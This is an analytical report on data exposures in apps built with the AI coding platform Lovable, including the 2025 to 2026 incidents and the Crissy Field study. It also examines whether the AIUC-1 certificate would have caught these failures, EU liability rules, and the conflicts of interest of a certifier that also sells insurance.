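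Supabase's change to its defaults has the same limitation. According to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such monitoring, Supabase stopped making new tables reachable from the browser by default on 30 October 2026, but existing tables stayed reachable. The problem outlasted Lovable's first fixes. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that in web archives from December 2025 to September 2026, the security firm Crissy Field found thousands of Lovable apps that gave out data without a login.

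### The student app of February 2026

Palmer's script tested many apps for one flaw. In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, examined a single app closely and found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. The app was an AI tool for education that Lovable hosted and featured on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views.

The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports 18,697 exposed user records. These included 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis, and some of the users were probably minors.

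The worst flaw was a reversed login check that gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had logged in. Presumably only part of the app relied on this check, or its users would soon have complained. Unlike many of the flaws from 2025, this was a mistake in logic. Because a check existed, a scanner looking for missing rules could have overlooked the flaw. A person who tried a few functions without logging in would have had a good chance of noticing it.

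Khan chose one app, so his findings don't show how common such mistakes are. He also didn't find malware, despite TechRadar's headline. The article itself describes ordinary security flaws.

Lovable responded much as it had in its dispute over the CVE. According to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, which summarises a report by The Register, the company's position was that users are responsible for fixing security problems before they publish.

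Still, Lovable had promoted this app, as it had the ones in Palmer's sample. It could manually review the few projects it recommends to visitors, even though it can't do that for tens of millions of projects.

### The open projects of April 2026

The next failure was in Lovable's platform itself, so careful access rules did not protect against it. On 20 April 2026 a researcher who posts on X as @weezerOSINT showed that anyone with a free account could open other people's older public projects. The researcher downloaded the source code of one user's website and read a project's full chat history, which they said included names, email addresses and dates of birth. Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reported that screenshots appeared to confirm this. Employees of Nvidia, Microsoft, Uber and Spotify reportedly had accounts linked to affected projects.

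This kind of flaw is called broken object-level authorisation. The system checks that a user has logged in, but not whether that user is allowed to open the item they ask for.

Part of the trouble was that customers could easily have thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished app. Halborn's *Lovable data leak* explains that everything in a free account used to be public, including the code and the chats. Lovable began to tighten the settings in May 2025 and by the end of the year had made new projects private by default. But on 3 February 2026, while reorganising how its servers handled permissions, it accidentally exposed the chats of public projects again.

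Newer projects had better protection. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* quotes the researcher's comparison of two projects by the same developer, made using one free account. The account was denied access to a project created in April 2026 but could retrieve all the source code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier.

#### The reports that Lovable missed

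Lovable had warnings well before April. It receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that sorts them for software makers. SoftwareSeni's *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability*, drawing on Lovable's own account of the incident, dates the first report to 22 February and the researcher's to 3 March. HackerOne's staff closed both without passing them on, because they were working from outdated Lovable documentation about public projects. (SoftwareSeni names the researcher as Matt Palmer, but this looks like confusion with the 2025 case.)

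The 48 days reported in headlines run from the researcher's report on 3 March to the disclosure on 20 April. Lovable's reporting channel had received its first warning 57 days before the disclosure, and the chats had been open for 76 days by then.

#### Three statements in a week

Lovable first denied that there had been a breach. It said that people used to be able to read the chats of public projects but that this was "now no longer possible", and that enterprise customers had been unable to make new projects public since 25 May 2025. The chats may have been closed by the time Lovable posted this, since the company fixed the flaw within hours of learning about it. But the post made the exposure sound like an old product decision, when the chats had been open again since February.

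Late that evening, Lovable admitted that it had "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects". Osika apologised later in the week. He wrote that his team had learned of the problem from X because "our own vulnerability disclosure process was broken", and that Lovable, not HackerOne, was at fault. He also conceded that some product decisions now seemed "really out of touch with user expectations".

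Osika's version is the most believable of the three, partly because it was the least convenient for the company. It is also the most worrying for a buyer, because Lovable acted only after a public post, even though two outsiders had already described the problem to its own reporting service. Any software company can break a permission check by accident, but ignoring those reports was a separate failure. Within a month of the apology, Lovable promised to earn the AIUC-1 certificate.

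### The Red Access findings of May 2026

Red Access, an Israeli security startup, was researching shadow AI for its customers when it came across large numbers of apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify that anybody could open. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), published on 7 May, reported 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data.

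The larger figure covers everything that Red Access could reach, not only leaks. Most websites are meant to be reachable, so even a restaurant's menu would count. Red Access considered 5,000 of the total, or about 1.3%, to be a problem.

WIRED, which also interviewed the company's chief executive, Dor Zvi, described the smaller figure differently. According to PPC Land's *Vibe-coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data to the open web*, WIRED reported that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no access controls, and that close to 2,000 of these appeared to expose private data. Those 2,000 or so apps are about 0.5% of the 380,000. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) draws on both interviews but uses Axios's version. The accounts may differ because one outlet defined "sensitive" more strictly, and 2,000 is the safer number to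 quote for apps that leaked private data.

Neither account breaks down the totals by platform, so neither gives a failure rate for Lovable. The totals also can't be compared with Palmer's 10.3%. He tested whether databases returned more data than the page needed, while Red Access looked for apps that showed private material to anyone who opened them, so an app could pass one test and fail the other.

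Axios independently verified several of the exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, details of active clinical trials in the UK, and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with its customers. Red Access also found summaries of conversations between doctors and patients at a hospital. Some of the apps that Axios viewed went offline within days, after the companies learned about them.

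Lovable replied that the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details, so it couldn't verify or act on the findings. It said it was still investigating and had asked Red Access to have reports sent directly to the apps' owners. Base44 also complained about the missing addresses. Replit's chief executive said that a public app being accessible was "expected behavior", and that users could make one private with one click.

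The complaint about addresses is fair, since nobody can take down an app they can't identify. Replit's argument is less convincing. Researchers told Axios that some of the platforms made apps public by default, and many people never open the settings. Zvi said that his mother builds things with Lovable, and that he doesn't expect her to think about "role-based access".

Red Access also reported a different kind of problem: phishing sites that customers had deliberately made with Lovable. The sites imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's to trick people into giving up personal information, and the people at risk had never used Lovable themselves. Lovable said it had started to review and remove the sites.

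### Would AIUC-1 have caught these problems?

AIUC-1 didn't exist when Palmer scanned the showcase, and its secure-code requirement, B010, dates from 2026. We can still compare each failure with the July 2026 text and consider whether testers who examined only the agent would have noticed anything.

| Failure | Where it was | Most relevant controls | Would a test of the agent alone have found it? |
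|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed databases, 2025 | Generated apps | Secure patterns in generated code (B010) | Only if testers also attacked the apps it built |
| Student app, February 2026 | One generated app | Login and permission checks (B010) | Probably not |
| Open projects, April 2026 | Lovable's platform | Testing and approving changes (C002, E004) | No |
| Exposed apps, May 2026 | Generated apps and their settings | Access checks by default (B010) | Mostly not |
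| Phishing sites, May 2026 | Misuse by customers | Preventing misuse for cyber attacks (F001) | Yes |

The 2025 flaw would have been easy to find. If each new app had a 10.3% chance of an exposed database, as in Palmer's sample, testers who had the agent build 28 unrelated apps and then tried to read their databases would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one exposed database. Thousands of attempts to trick the agent into revealing a password would have missed the flaw, because the agent wrote the bad rules during ordinary work for customers, when nobody was attacking it.

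A reversed login check is harder to catch this way because the agent may make that mistake only once in thousands of apps, and this one may have been the owner's mistake instead. Testing each finished app before it goes live is a more practical safeguard, at least for apps that hold data about students or patients.

The agent may have built the Red Access apps as users described them. An internal dashboard with no login works fine until the owner publishes it to the open web. Testers could check whether the agent suggests a login when somebody uploads customer records, but they would also have to examine the platform's publishing settings.

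The phishing sites are the easiest case to test. A tester asks the agent for a copy of a bank's login page that emails the passwords to the copy's owner, and checks whether the agent refuses.

The April flaw was unrelated to the agent's behaviour, so no prompt would have revealed it. The rules on testing changes (C002) and approving them (E004) could have stopped the February change, but only if the auditor treated the servers that store projects and chats as part of the certified system. A more direct check would have been a separate test of the platform in which one account tries to open another's projects. Even that test could have missed the flaw, because a tester would naturally create new projects, and the platform correctly blocked access to those but not to old ones.

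The same flaw also makes it look more serious that A008's measure for keeping secrets out of stored conversations is optional. For 76 days, anyone with a free account could see any key a customer had pasted into the chat of a public project, when the customer might have expected that, at worst, Lovable's support staff could see it.

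## Does the certificate cover the apps that people build with Lovable?

Lovable's AIUC-1 certificate covers the platform and its agent but not the apps people build with them, as Lovable tells its users. It may still make those apps safer indirectly, because the standard calls for the agent to follow secure coding patterns, but how much safer is unknown. A German study published in November 2026 found that thousands of Lovable apps exposed records with email addresses to anyone who opened the apps, but it mostly covered the months before the certificate.

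### Platform, agent and app

A buyer who hears that "Lovable is certified" might think that outsiders can't break into Lovable's systems, that the agent usually writes secure code, or that the particular app they're looking at is secure. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Nobody had to break into Lovable's platform to read the databases that Matt Palmer found in 2025, and in April 2026 the platform exposed old projects regardless of how well their owners had written their access rules.

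| Claim | Relevant part of AIUC-1 | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable's platform is secure | Controls on customer isolation, access and penetration testing | Which of Lovable's systems the auditor examined |
| The agent tends to write secure code | Secure patterns in generated code (B010) | How often the agent succeeds |
| This particular app is secure | None | Whether anyone has tested it |

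Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will produce many insecure apps if enough people use it. If the agent writes the right access rule for 99% of database tables, and its mistakes are independent, an app with ten tables has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of having no mistakes. Out of a million such apps, about 96,000 would have at least one table with the wrong rule. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a confusing request is likely to affect several tables at once, so fewer apps would have wrong rules but each would have more of them. An auditor could still truthfully report that the agent gets 99% of its rules right.

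The app also keeps changing after the agent has finished. Its owner may loosen a rule to get rid of an error message, add a table by hand, or open a staff tool to customers. An auditor who examined Lovable in early summer could not have known about these changes.

### What AIUC told the Financial Stability Board

On 22 July 2026, the day Lovable announced its certificate, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate can inform a bank's checks but doesn't by itself show that the bank has set up a particular use properly. AIUC also asked the Board to distinguish certification from assurance, by which it means examining a particular use in its real surroundings and judging whether its controls work. AIUC said neither should imply "a guarantee of safety" or relieve the bank of its responsibility.

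This position is sensible, and AIUC deserves credit for putting a limit on its own product in writing. AIUC could also gain from the advice. It has disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance, and a bank that can't rely on the provider's certificate may pay for more assurance.

AIUC had in mind a bank that runs a certified agent with its own data and permissions. An app built with Lovable, such as a clinic's booking site, is further removed from the certificate. The bank runs the product that the auditor examined, but visitors to the clinic's site use different software, which may not have existed at the time of the audit.

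The submission describes what a review of one specific use should record. For the clinic, it might look like this:

- The clinic writes down what the app is for, who may use it and what each person may see. AIUC calls this the "operating envelope".
- Someone other than the builder logs in as one patient and tries to open another patient's appointments, then tries again without logging in.
- The reviewer notes what failed, what the clinic fixed and which risks remain, and a named person decides whether to go live.
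- The clinic repeats the relevant tests after a change that matters, such as adding a second doctor or a payment service.

AIUC recommends independent testing for important or high-risk uses, and says a bank's own staff can do it if they have the skills and took no part in the development. An app that handles medical appointments needs this testing, while one for ordering lunch doesn't. Many Lovable customers have nobody in the firm besides the app's builder who knows how to test it.

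### The Crissy Field study

In early November 2026, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt published the findings of Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg. According to TrustList's *Study finds 24,664 Lovable-built sites hand out database rows*, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and identified 159,041 Lovable projects published between December 2025 and September 2026. They focused on the 34,545 that stored their data with Supabase. In 24,664 of these, the visitor's browser received database records as soon as the page loaded, without a login or a click.

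The researchers then used the key that each page sends to every visitor to query the databases for more data. They only read data and didn't download whole databases. They found 10,560 tables holding email addresses across 7,403 sites.

| Group | Number | Share of the previous group | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 | | 100% |
| Stored data with Supabase | 34,545 | 21.7% | 21.7% |
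| Sent records without a login | 24,664 | 71.4% | 15.5% |
| Had tables with email addresses | 7,403 | 30.0% | 4.7% |

The same 7,403 sites can appear as 30%, 21% (of the projects using Supabase) or 4.7%, depending on what an article divides by. The 30% figure has had the most attention, but it leaves out every Supabase project that sent nothing. The 4.7% figure is too low because it includes the 124,496 projects outside the Supabase group as if the researchers had found them clean. The 21% figure is the most useful for someone who has a Lovable app with a Supabase database, though it counts email addresses, not confirmed leaks.

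Some of the data the researchers read was plainly private. TrustList lists a German lifestyle forum with more than 80,000 profiles, including names, dates of birth and gender, and over 200,000 chat messages. Apps that sold tickets and food exposed buyers' addresses, payment details and ticket codes, and a stranger might use a ticket code that was still valid. A property app exposed AI-written summaries of internal emails about tenants. Other sites held more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, tens of thousands of contracts, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent its customers.

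#### The authors' caveats

Crissy Field warns against treating the 30% as "a confirmed data leak rate". Some of the addresses may be public contact details or test data, which would make the figure too high. The count also left out personal records without an email address, which makes it too low. Crissy Field says the two errors partly cancel out, but it couldn't measure by how much. The company also says that it read only part of each dataset, that it couldn't tell whether anyone had misused the data, and that Common Crawl isn't a representative sample of Lovable apps. KIberblick points out that Crissy Field sells security checks.

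*Lovable AI Data Leak*, a personal blog post by Ganglani (2026), reports a further step that would bring the count closer to the number of real leaks. The researchers ran a classifier over the records, kept only the cases in which it was at least 85% confident, and flagged about 4,000 apps as exposing sensitive data. Ganglani gives this as 15.9% of all the Supabase apps, but that would be nearly 5,500. The percentage fits the 24,664 sites that sent records, since 15.9% of those is about 3,900. If that is the right base, roughly 11% of the Supabase projects exposed something sensitive, close to Palmer's 10.3% from 2025. The two studies sampled and tested apps differently, so the similar figures don't show that the exposure rate stayed the same.

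Ganglani adds that the researchers skipped Lovable's own database feature, which dates from late 2025. If so, the study provides very little evidence about customers who have used that feature, and they may be better or worse off.

#### Lovable's reply

Handelsblatt, which had received its first tips in August, put the findings to Lovable. According to KIberblick, Lovable called it an industry-wide problem.

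Some evidence supports that. Abbi Labs cites a September study by the security firm UpGuard, which checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables anyone could read, or 5.4%. Of those, 9,104 held personal data. KIberblick mentions a smaller investigation from May, in which Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found nearly half of their Supabase databases open.

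UpGuard used a narrower test, so the 5.4% figure doesn't show that Lovable's apps are several times worse than average. UpGuard queried each database for a table called "users", so a clinic that kept its records in a table called "patients" would have passed. The estimates range from one in twenty to one in two, and the spread mostly reflects differences in the sample and the test. Lovable is right that other people's apps have the same problem. But it didn't explain in its reply why so many apps got through its own checks, and it has offered some form of security scan since April 2025, well before the study period began.

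### Did the certificate make any difference?

The study isn't enough to answer this. Of the 304 days from the start of December 2025 to the end of September 2026, 233 (77%) came before Lovable announced the certificate, and the published figures don't separate out the apps from the remaining ten weeks. Even if they did, an app that appeared in the archive in August might have been months old, with rules that an earlier version of the agent wrote.

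Many of the records may also be public on purpose, such as concert listings or blog posts, which is the main reason not to treat 24,664 as a count of leaks. An outsider looking at a finished app often has to guess what its owner intended.

A before-and-after comparison around 22 July could also understate any improvement, which may have started in the spring. Lovable's safeguards had to be working before it could pass the audit, and the May white paper described some that already existed. Including later months could instead overstate Lovable's effect, because Supabase changed its defaults on 30 October, which might have made new apps safer even if Lovable had done nothing.

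#### A comparison that could measure it

The best test would use apps built for the purpose rather than existing ones. Researchers could write a few hundred requests, such as "a booking site where patients see only their own appointments", and give them all to two versions of the agent, one from before the B010 safeguards and one with them. They would then attack every app, both from two accounts and without logging in. Because the researchers wrote the requests, they would know who was supposed to see what.

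This test wouldn't need a huge sample. If 10% of apps had an exposed table before the safeguards and 5% had one afterwards, about 430 apps from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lovable could run the test itself if it can still run the old version of the agent, and buyers would learn much more from the result than from another count of simulated attacks.

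Outsiders without access to old versions could compare Lovable with similar platforms that have no certificate. They would build apps from the same requests on each platform at two dates and calculate:

Effect = (Lovable's change in failure rate) − (other platforms' change in failure rate)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lovable's rate fell from 20% to 12% while the others' fell from 18% to 15%. Better models and safer defaults at Supabase would presumably have helped everyone, so the 3-point improvement elsewhere is a rough estimate of what would have happened at Lovable anyway. That leaves 5 points for whatever Lovable did differently. Some of those points might have nothing to do with AIUC-1, since Lovable was under pressure to improve after a bad spring. Including several certified platforms in the comparison would make it easier to separate the effect of the standard from the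 effect of the company.

### Scans, trust centres and connectors

Lovable has its own safeguards for generated apps, separate from the certificate. The most important is an automatic security scan before publication, but KIberblick explains that this is only a quick scan. The customer has to start the more thorough deep scan from the app's security page.

The people who most need the deep scan are less likely to run it. A programmer who knows what an access rule is will probably think of it, but a sales manager who has never heard of one will press "publish" and see that the quick scan found nothing. Lovable could start the deep scan automatically whenever an app stores personal details. This would use some computing time and slow down publishing, but the riskier apps would get the better check.

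Scans are much worse at catching a rule that suits one app but not another, such as the one that let any logged-in user read the sales manager's customer table. The simplest way to find such a mistake is still to log in with an account that should have no access and see what data the app returns, as KIberblick recommends.

#### Trust centres

In August 2026, Lovable gave every published app a trust centre. The Next Web reports that the centre reads the app's controls directly, so the builder can't fill in flattering answers. It covers vulnerability checks, a list of the app's packages (a "software bill of materials"), a record of which version is live, health monitoring and reviews of database authorisation.

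A corporate buyer can use the list to check, for instance, whether the app includes a popular package that turns out to contain malicious code. Before August, a founder who couldn't program had little to show a customer's security team.

The authorisation entry can show that a review took place, but a buyer would also want to know what the review tested and whether it compared the rules with the owner's intentions. The app's trust centre is Lovable's own automatic report on software that Lovable's agent wrote, but a buyer who sees it alongside Lovable's AIUC-1 certificate might assume that an outside auditor has approved the app.

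#### Connectors for each user

The other August feature changes how an app reaches outside services. Suppose the clinic's app shows doctors their Google calendars. The easy way to build this is to fetch every calendar through one administrator's account, but then a bug could show any doctor's calendar to anyone. With the new connectors, each doctor signs in with their own account, and the app can open only what that doctor can. According to The Next Web, this works with Google, Microsoft, Slack, Salesforce and HubSpot.

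This feature offers the firmest protection of all, because Google enforces the permissions and the app's code can't override them. But it protects only the data that stays with Google. If the app copies the appointments into its own database to load faster, the clinic again depends on the app's access rules. The protection also applies only if the builder chooses the connector for individual users.

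| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick scan | Missing rules and rules open to everyone | Rules that let in the wrong logged-in users |
| Deep scan | More subtle flaws in the app | Anything, if the customer never starts it |
| Trust centre | Known bad packages, unclear versions, checks that nobody ran | Mistakes that the underlying checks also missed |
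| Connectors for each user | One shared account with access to everything | Data that the app has copied into its own database |

Crissy Field, which TrustList quotes, says that automated checks are "no substitute for a professional security assessment". The firm sells such assessments, so it has an interest in saying this, but its study does suggest that the automatic checks were missing a lot. It advises app owners to have access rules and the separation between accounts reviewed before the app holds real customer data, and again after any significant change.

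### Who is responsible?

TrustList notes that under Lovable's terms of service, customers are responsible for the applications they build and for the data in them. In its documentation, Lovable also tells users to ensure that their app meets the security requirements of its purpose. Lovable has held this position since it disputed the 2025 vulnerability record.

AIUC-1 doesn't change that division of responsibility or require Lovable to state it explicitly. AIUC lists evidence of how vendors and customers share responsibility under E017, one of its optional requirements.

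Terms like these are normal for software companies, but they fit awkwardly with how Lovable describes its customers. In September, Osika answered critics of AI-built software at a conference in San Francisco. *We're way past vibes* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Osika as saying that the people closest to a problem should build the software for it, "not people with certain types of certifications". Osika's examples were people in marketing, finance and HR. It is reasonable for them to design a tool, but the terms also make them responsible for ensuring that strangers can't read its database.

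Customers also have duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. KIberblick warns that if an app exposes personal data, Article 33 may require its operator to notify the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. A clinic that hears about a leak from a journalist on Friday evening would have until Monday evening to work out what happened, even if nobody there can read the app's code.

The terms bind only Lovable and its customer. A patient whose records leaked never agreed to them, so the patient's rights depend on the law.

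#### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive on defective products, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubts about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product, including software that people use over the internet. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

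In August, The Next Web wrote that product liability law would apply to developers only if a court accepted that an autonomous system was involved. The new directive makes this less of an obstacle because it covers both ordinary software and AI.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. This excludes most of what has gone wrong with Lovable apps so far.

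| What happens | Could the victim claim under the new directive? |
|---|---|
| A clinic's app drops an allergy warning and a patient falls seriously ill | Yes, if a defect in the app caused the illness |
| A family's photo app deletes their only copies | Yes, for the financial loss |
| A shop's app deletes its order database | No, because the shop uses the data professionally |
| An app exposes patients' names and addresses | Not for the loss of privacy alone, though the GDPR may allow a claim |

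In the allergy case, the patient would have to identify the manufacturer. The clinic is an obvious candidate because it had the app made and put it into use. The patient might also argue that Lovable manufactured the app, since its agent wrote every line, or that Lovable supplied a defective component, such as the hosting or the login system. The directive was written with two kinds of companies in mind, those that write software and those that build it into their products. A service that turns one sentence from a receptionist into a finished application doesn't fit either role neatly, so courts will have to decide how to treat it.

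If a court treated Lovable as a manufacturer, its terms of service would not protect it from the patient's claim, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract. The terms could still affect how Lovable and the clinic share the cost of compensation. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software after release, as Lovable does with apps it hosts, may also be liable for defects caused by a later update or a missing security update.

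Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details will differ somewhat. A private certificate such as AIUC-1 is not a defence under the directive. The certificate could help the patient, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible, and that might include Lovable's unpublished audit report.

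## Can a certifier that also sells insurance be impartial?

Most people who rely on Lovable's certificate will never read the audit report behind it, so they have to trust AIUC's judgment. AIUC earns money when it certifies an agent and again when the vendor buys insurance, so it has two financial reasons to approve an agent. Its founders argue that insurance also gives it a reason to refuse certification, because AIUC loses money when an insured agent fails. Few certifiers have that incentive, but AIUC hasn't published how much it would lose, and it pays no claims for a failure if the certified vendor never bought a policy.

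### One company, several roles

Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The vendor being certified chooses its own auditor. Zeltser also cites security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

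A conflict of interest can matter even when everyone is honest. Suppose a test finds a worrying weakness a week before a vendor plans to announce its certificate. A delay would embarrass the vendor and postpone AIUC's insurance sale, and the auditor might lose next year's work. All three would be relieved to find that the weakness was minor, and the customers it might harm have no say.

Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant, so no conflict of interest affects its conclusions. This removes one conflict, since the firm never assesses its own advice, but the vendor still decides whether to hire it again.

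AIUC, by contrast, helps vendors close gaps before it tests and certifies them. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani described this work in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. He said the largest customer needed only a few hours from its security team. The smallest had two or three employees, and AIUC worked closely with them to put the required safeguards in place and fix what the tests had found.

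Firms that certify companies under ISO 42001 may point out where a client could improve, but they may not recommend specific solutions or carry out the client's internal audits under any name. These rules appear in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian body that accredits certifiers. They don't apply to AIUC-1, but AIUC's work for its smallest customer would probably break them. Lovable has plenty of engineers and presumably needed much less help, so the conflict of interest may have been minor in its case.

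The joint white paper raises a different concern, because a company that helps to shape the rules may steer them towards what it already does. The standard had gained two requirements for coding agents by the time AIUC certified Lovable, but there is no public evidence that Lovable steered them in its favour. Anyone writing rules for agents also needs to hear from the people who build them. Dattani said AIUC takes suggestions from the vendors it certifies, as well as from researchers and the security chiefs of large companies. If AIUC published who had proposed each change, outsiders could check for favouritism.

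### The comparison with credit ratings

Zeltser considers the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis the closest precedent. Banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid agencies to grade how likely each bond was to pay out. Because the banks chose the agency, one that graded too strictly could lose work to a rival. The agencies gave top grades to many bonds that later failed, and investors took the losses after the agencies had collected their fees.

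AIUC doesn't face quite the same pressure as the rating agencies did. A bank could take its bonds to another agency, but a vendor that AIUC turns down can't get an AIUC-1 certificate from anyone else and can only look for a more lenient auditor. That may change. In *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, expects rival standards for agents from the US standards agency NIST, from ISO or from industry groups. AIUC would then have to compete for vendors much as the rating agencies competed for banks.

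Having a single certifier carries its own risk. In its July submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and then warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". If every coding platform passes the same tests, a gap in those tests can leave them all with the same weakness while their customers feel safe. The warning applies to AIUC's own business because it runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate.

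More certifiers would make shared mistakes less likely, but they would also let vendors look for the most lenient one. AIUC asked that assessors be open about their independence and conflicts of interest, which would help however many certifiers there are. Disclosure would let buyers know about a conflict, but it wouldn't give AIUC a reason to fail a paying customer.

### AIUC's reply

Rune Kvist, the chief executive, says that insurance gives a certifier a reason to keep its standards high. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the rating agency Moody's had no financial stake beyond people's trust, so it could lower its standards and leave others to bear the losses. A company whose income depends on insurance claims can't do that for long.

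The history of insurance offers some support. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia had to pay when a customer's house burned down. Kvist describes how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company therefore set rules on how far apart houses should stand and whether they could be under tall trees, then sent inspectors to check. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could reward careful AI companies in the same way.

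People outside AIUC cite similar precedents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association still drafts model safety codes, which most state and local governments adopt. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, traces Underwriters Laboratories, whose "UL" mark appears on electrical products, to a bureau that began in 1894 with fire insurers' backing. Weil (2026) explains in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that those insurers needed honest assessments of electricity because they paid when buildings burned. Car insurers have a similar reason to fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates car safety.

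Insurance can also discourage pointless rules. Dattani argued that an insurer with lax requirements pays more claims, while one with requirements unrelated to real risks will struggle to sell policies. A certifier can also learn from claims what its tests are missing. Why You Should Join adds that AIUC has both money at risk, which an ordinary auditor lacks, and the skill to attack an AI agent, which an ordinary insurer lacks.

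This is a serious case, but it leaves out who pays the tester. Franklin's company paid its own inspectors and car insurers pay for crash ratings, but vendors pay AIUC. Weil notes that manufacturers now pay UL too, and that the arrangement still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. Buyers want a mark they can trust, so manufacturers want rigorous tests. That reasoning applies to a company worried about its own data on Lovable, but it is less convincing for patients whose records end up in a clinic's app, since they didn't choose Lovable and may never have heard of it. Weil was writing about the developers of the most advanced AI models, but he makes the more general point that a verifier needs to bear risk and that even this isn't sufficient.

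### How much does the certifier have to lose?

A small model shows how much AIUC's reply depends on its share of the losses. Suppose a vendor pays the certifier a fee F and then buys a policy that earns the certifier a commission C. The agent has a probability p of causing an insured loss L during the year, and the certifier bears a share s of that loss. Its expected profit from saying yes, ignoring the cost of the work, is:

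F + C − s × p × L

Saying yes pays as long as p is below:

p* = (F + C) ÷ (s × L)

The figures in this example are invented. The fee is $100,000 and the loss is $5 million. The policy costs $250,000 a year, and the certifier earns a 20% commission on it, or $50,000.

| Certifier's share of losses (s) | Certifying pays until the chance of a loss reaches | Most it would spend on tests that cut this chance by 2 points |
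|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | $100,000 |
| 50% | 6% | $50,000 |
| 20% | 15% | $20,000 |
| 10% | 30% | $10,000 |
| 3% | 100% | $3,000 |

With a 10% share, the certifier makes money by approving an agent that has nearly a one in three chance of causing a $5 million loss within the year. With a 3% share, it breaks even on an agent that is certain to cause that loss. The last column matters more for everyday work, since few certifiers would knowingly approve a terrible agent. Extra tests that save the insurers $100,000 on average are worth only $10,000 to a certifier with a 10% share, so it will probably stop testing too early.

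The first row understates the risk a full insurer would accept, because a company that bore all the losses would also keep the whole premium. It would accept a risk of up to 7%, which is still far below 30%.

Kvist also said that if there were large losses, the insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Suppose a $5 million claim has a 20% chance of ending a business worth $20 million. A certifier with a 10% share of the claim would then lose $500,000 directly and, on average, another $4 million in future profits. The highest risk it would accept falls from 30% to about 3.3%, so the fear of going out of business could make AIUC almost as careful as if it bore every loss.

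This is probably the best argument for trusting AIUC, but it relies on reputation, and the rating agencies had reputations to protect too. AIUC is in a somewhat better position because a few insurers see all the claims and can end the relationship, while the investors who relied on bond ratings were scattered and had no contract to cancel.

The threat is also more effective when claims come quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers' usual statistical methods will struggle to keep pace with AI. If a flawed access rule takes three years to cause a claim, Lovable will have changed its agent many times by then. AIUC could say, perhaps correctly, that its current tests would have caught the flaw.

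### What is known of AIUC's share

AIUC's actual share is not public. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers without paying the claims itself. The insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so that after large losses "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". He gave no percentages.

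Why You Should Join describes a weaker link between AIUC's earnings and claims, since such a firm usually gets most of its income from commission on premiums, and any bonus would depend on sales as well as claims. The commission rewards AIUC for selling more insurance, whatever happens to the agents later. Mindgard also notes that AIUC has less at stake than an insurer that carries the whole risk.

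Mindgard names Beazley as one of the insurers that fund AIUC's policies, but doesn't give a source. Beazley manages syndicates at Lloyd's, so its involvement would support the reported connection with the market. Beazley would also have good reason to examine the certification process for itself, because it would have far more money at risk than AIUC.

Another limitation of a bonus is that AIUC can't lose more than the whole of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insurers expect a $3 million profit and will give AIUC 20% of it, or $600,000. An unexpected $1 million claim would cost AIUC $200,000, or 20% of the claim. A $10 million claim would wipe out the $600,000 bonus, which is 6% of the claim. A $50 million claim would cost AIUC the same $600,000, or 1.2%. Apart from the threat to its future business, AIUC would have the least reason, relative to the size of the loss, to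 worry about the worst failures.

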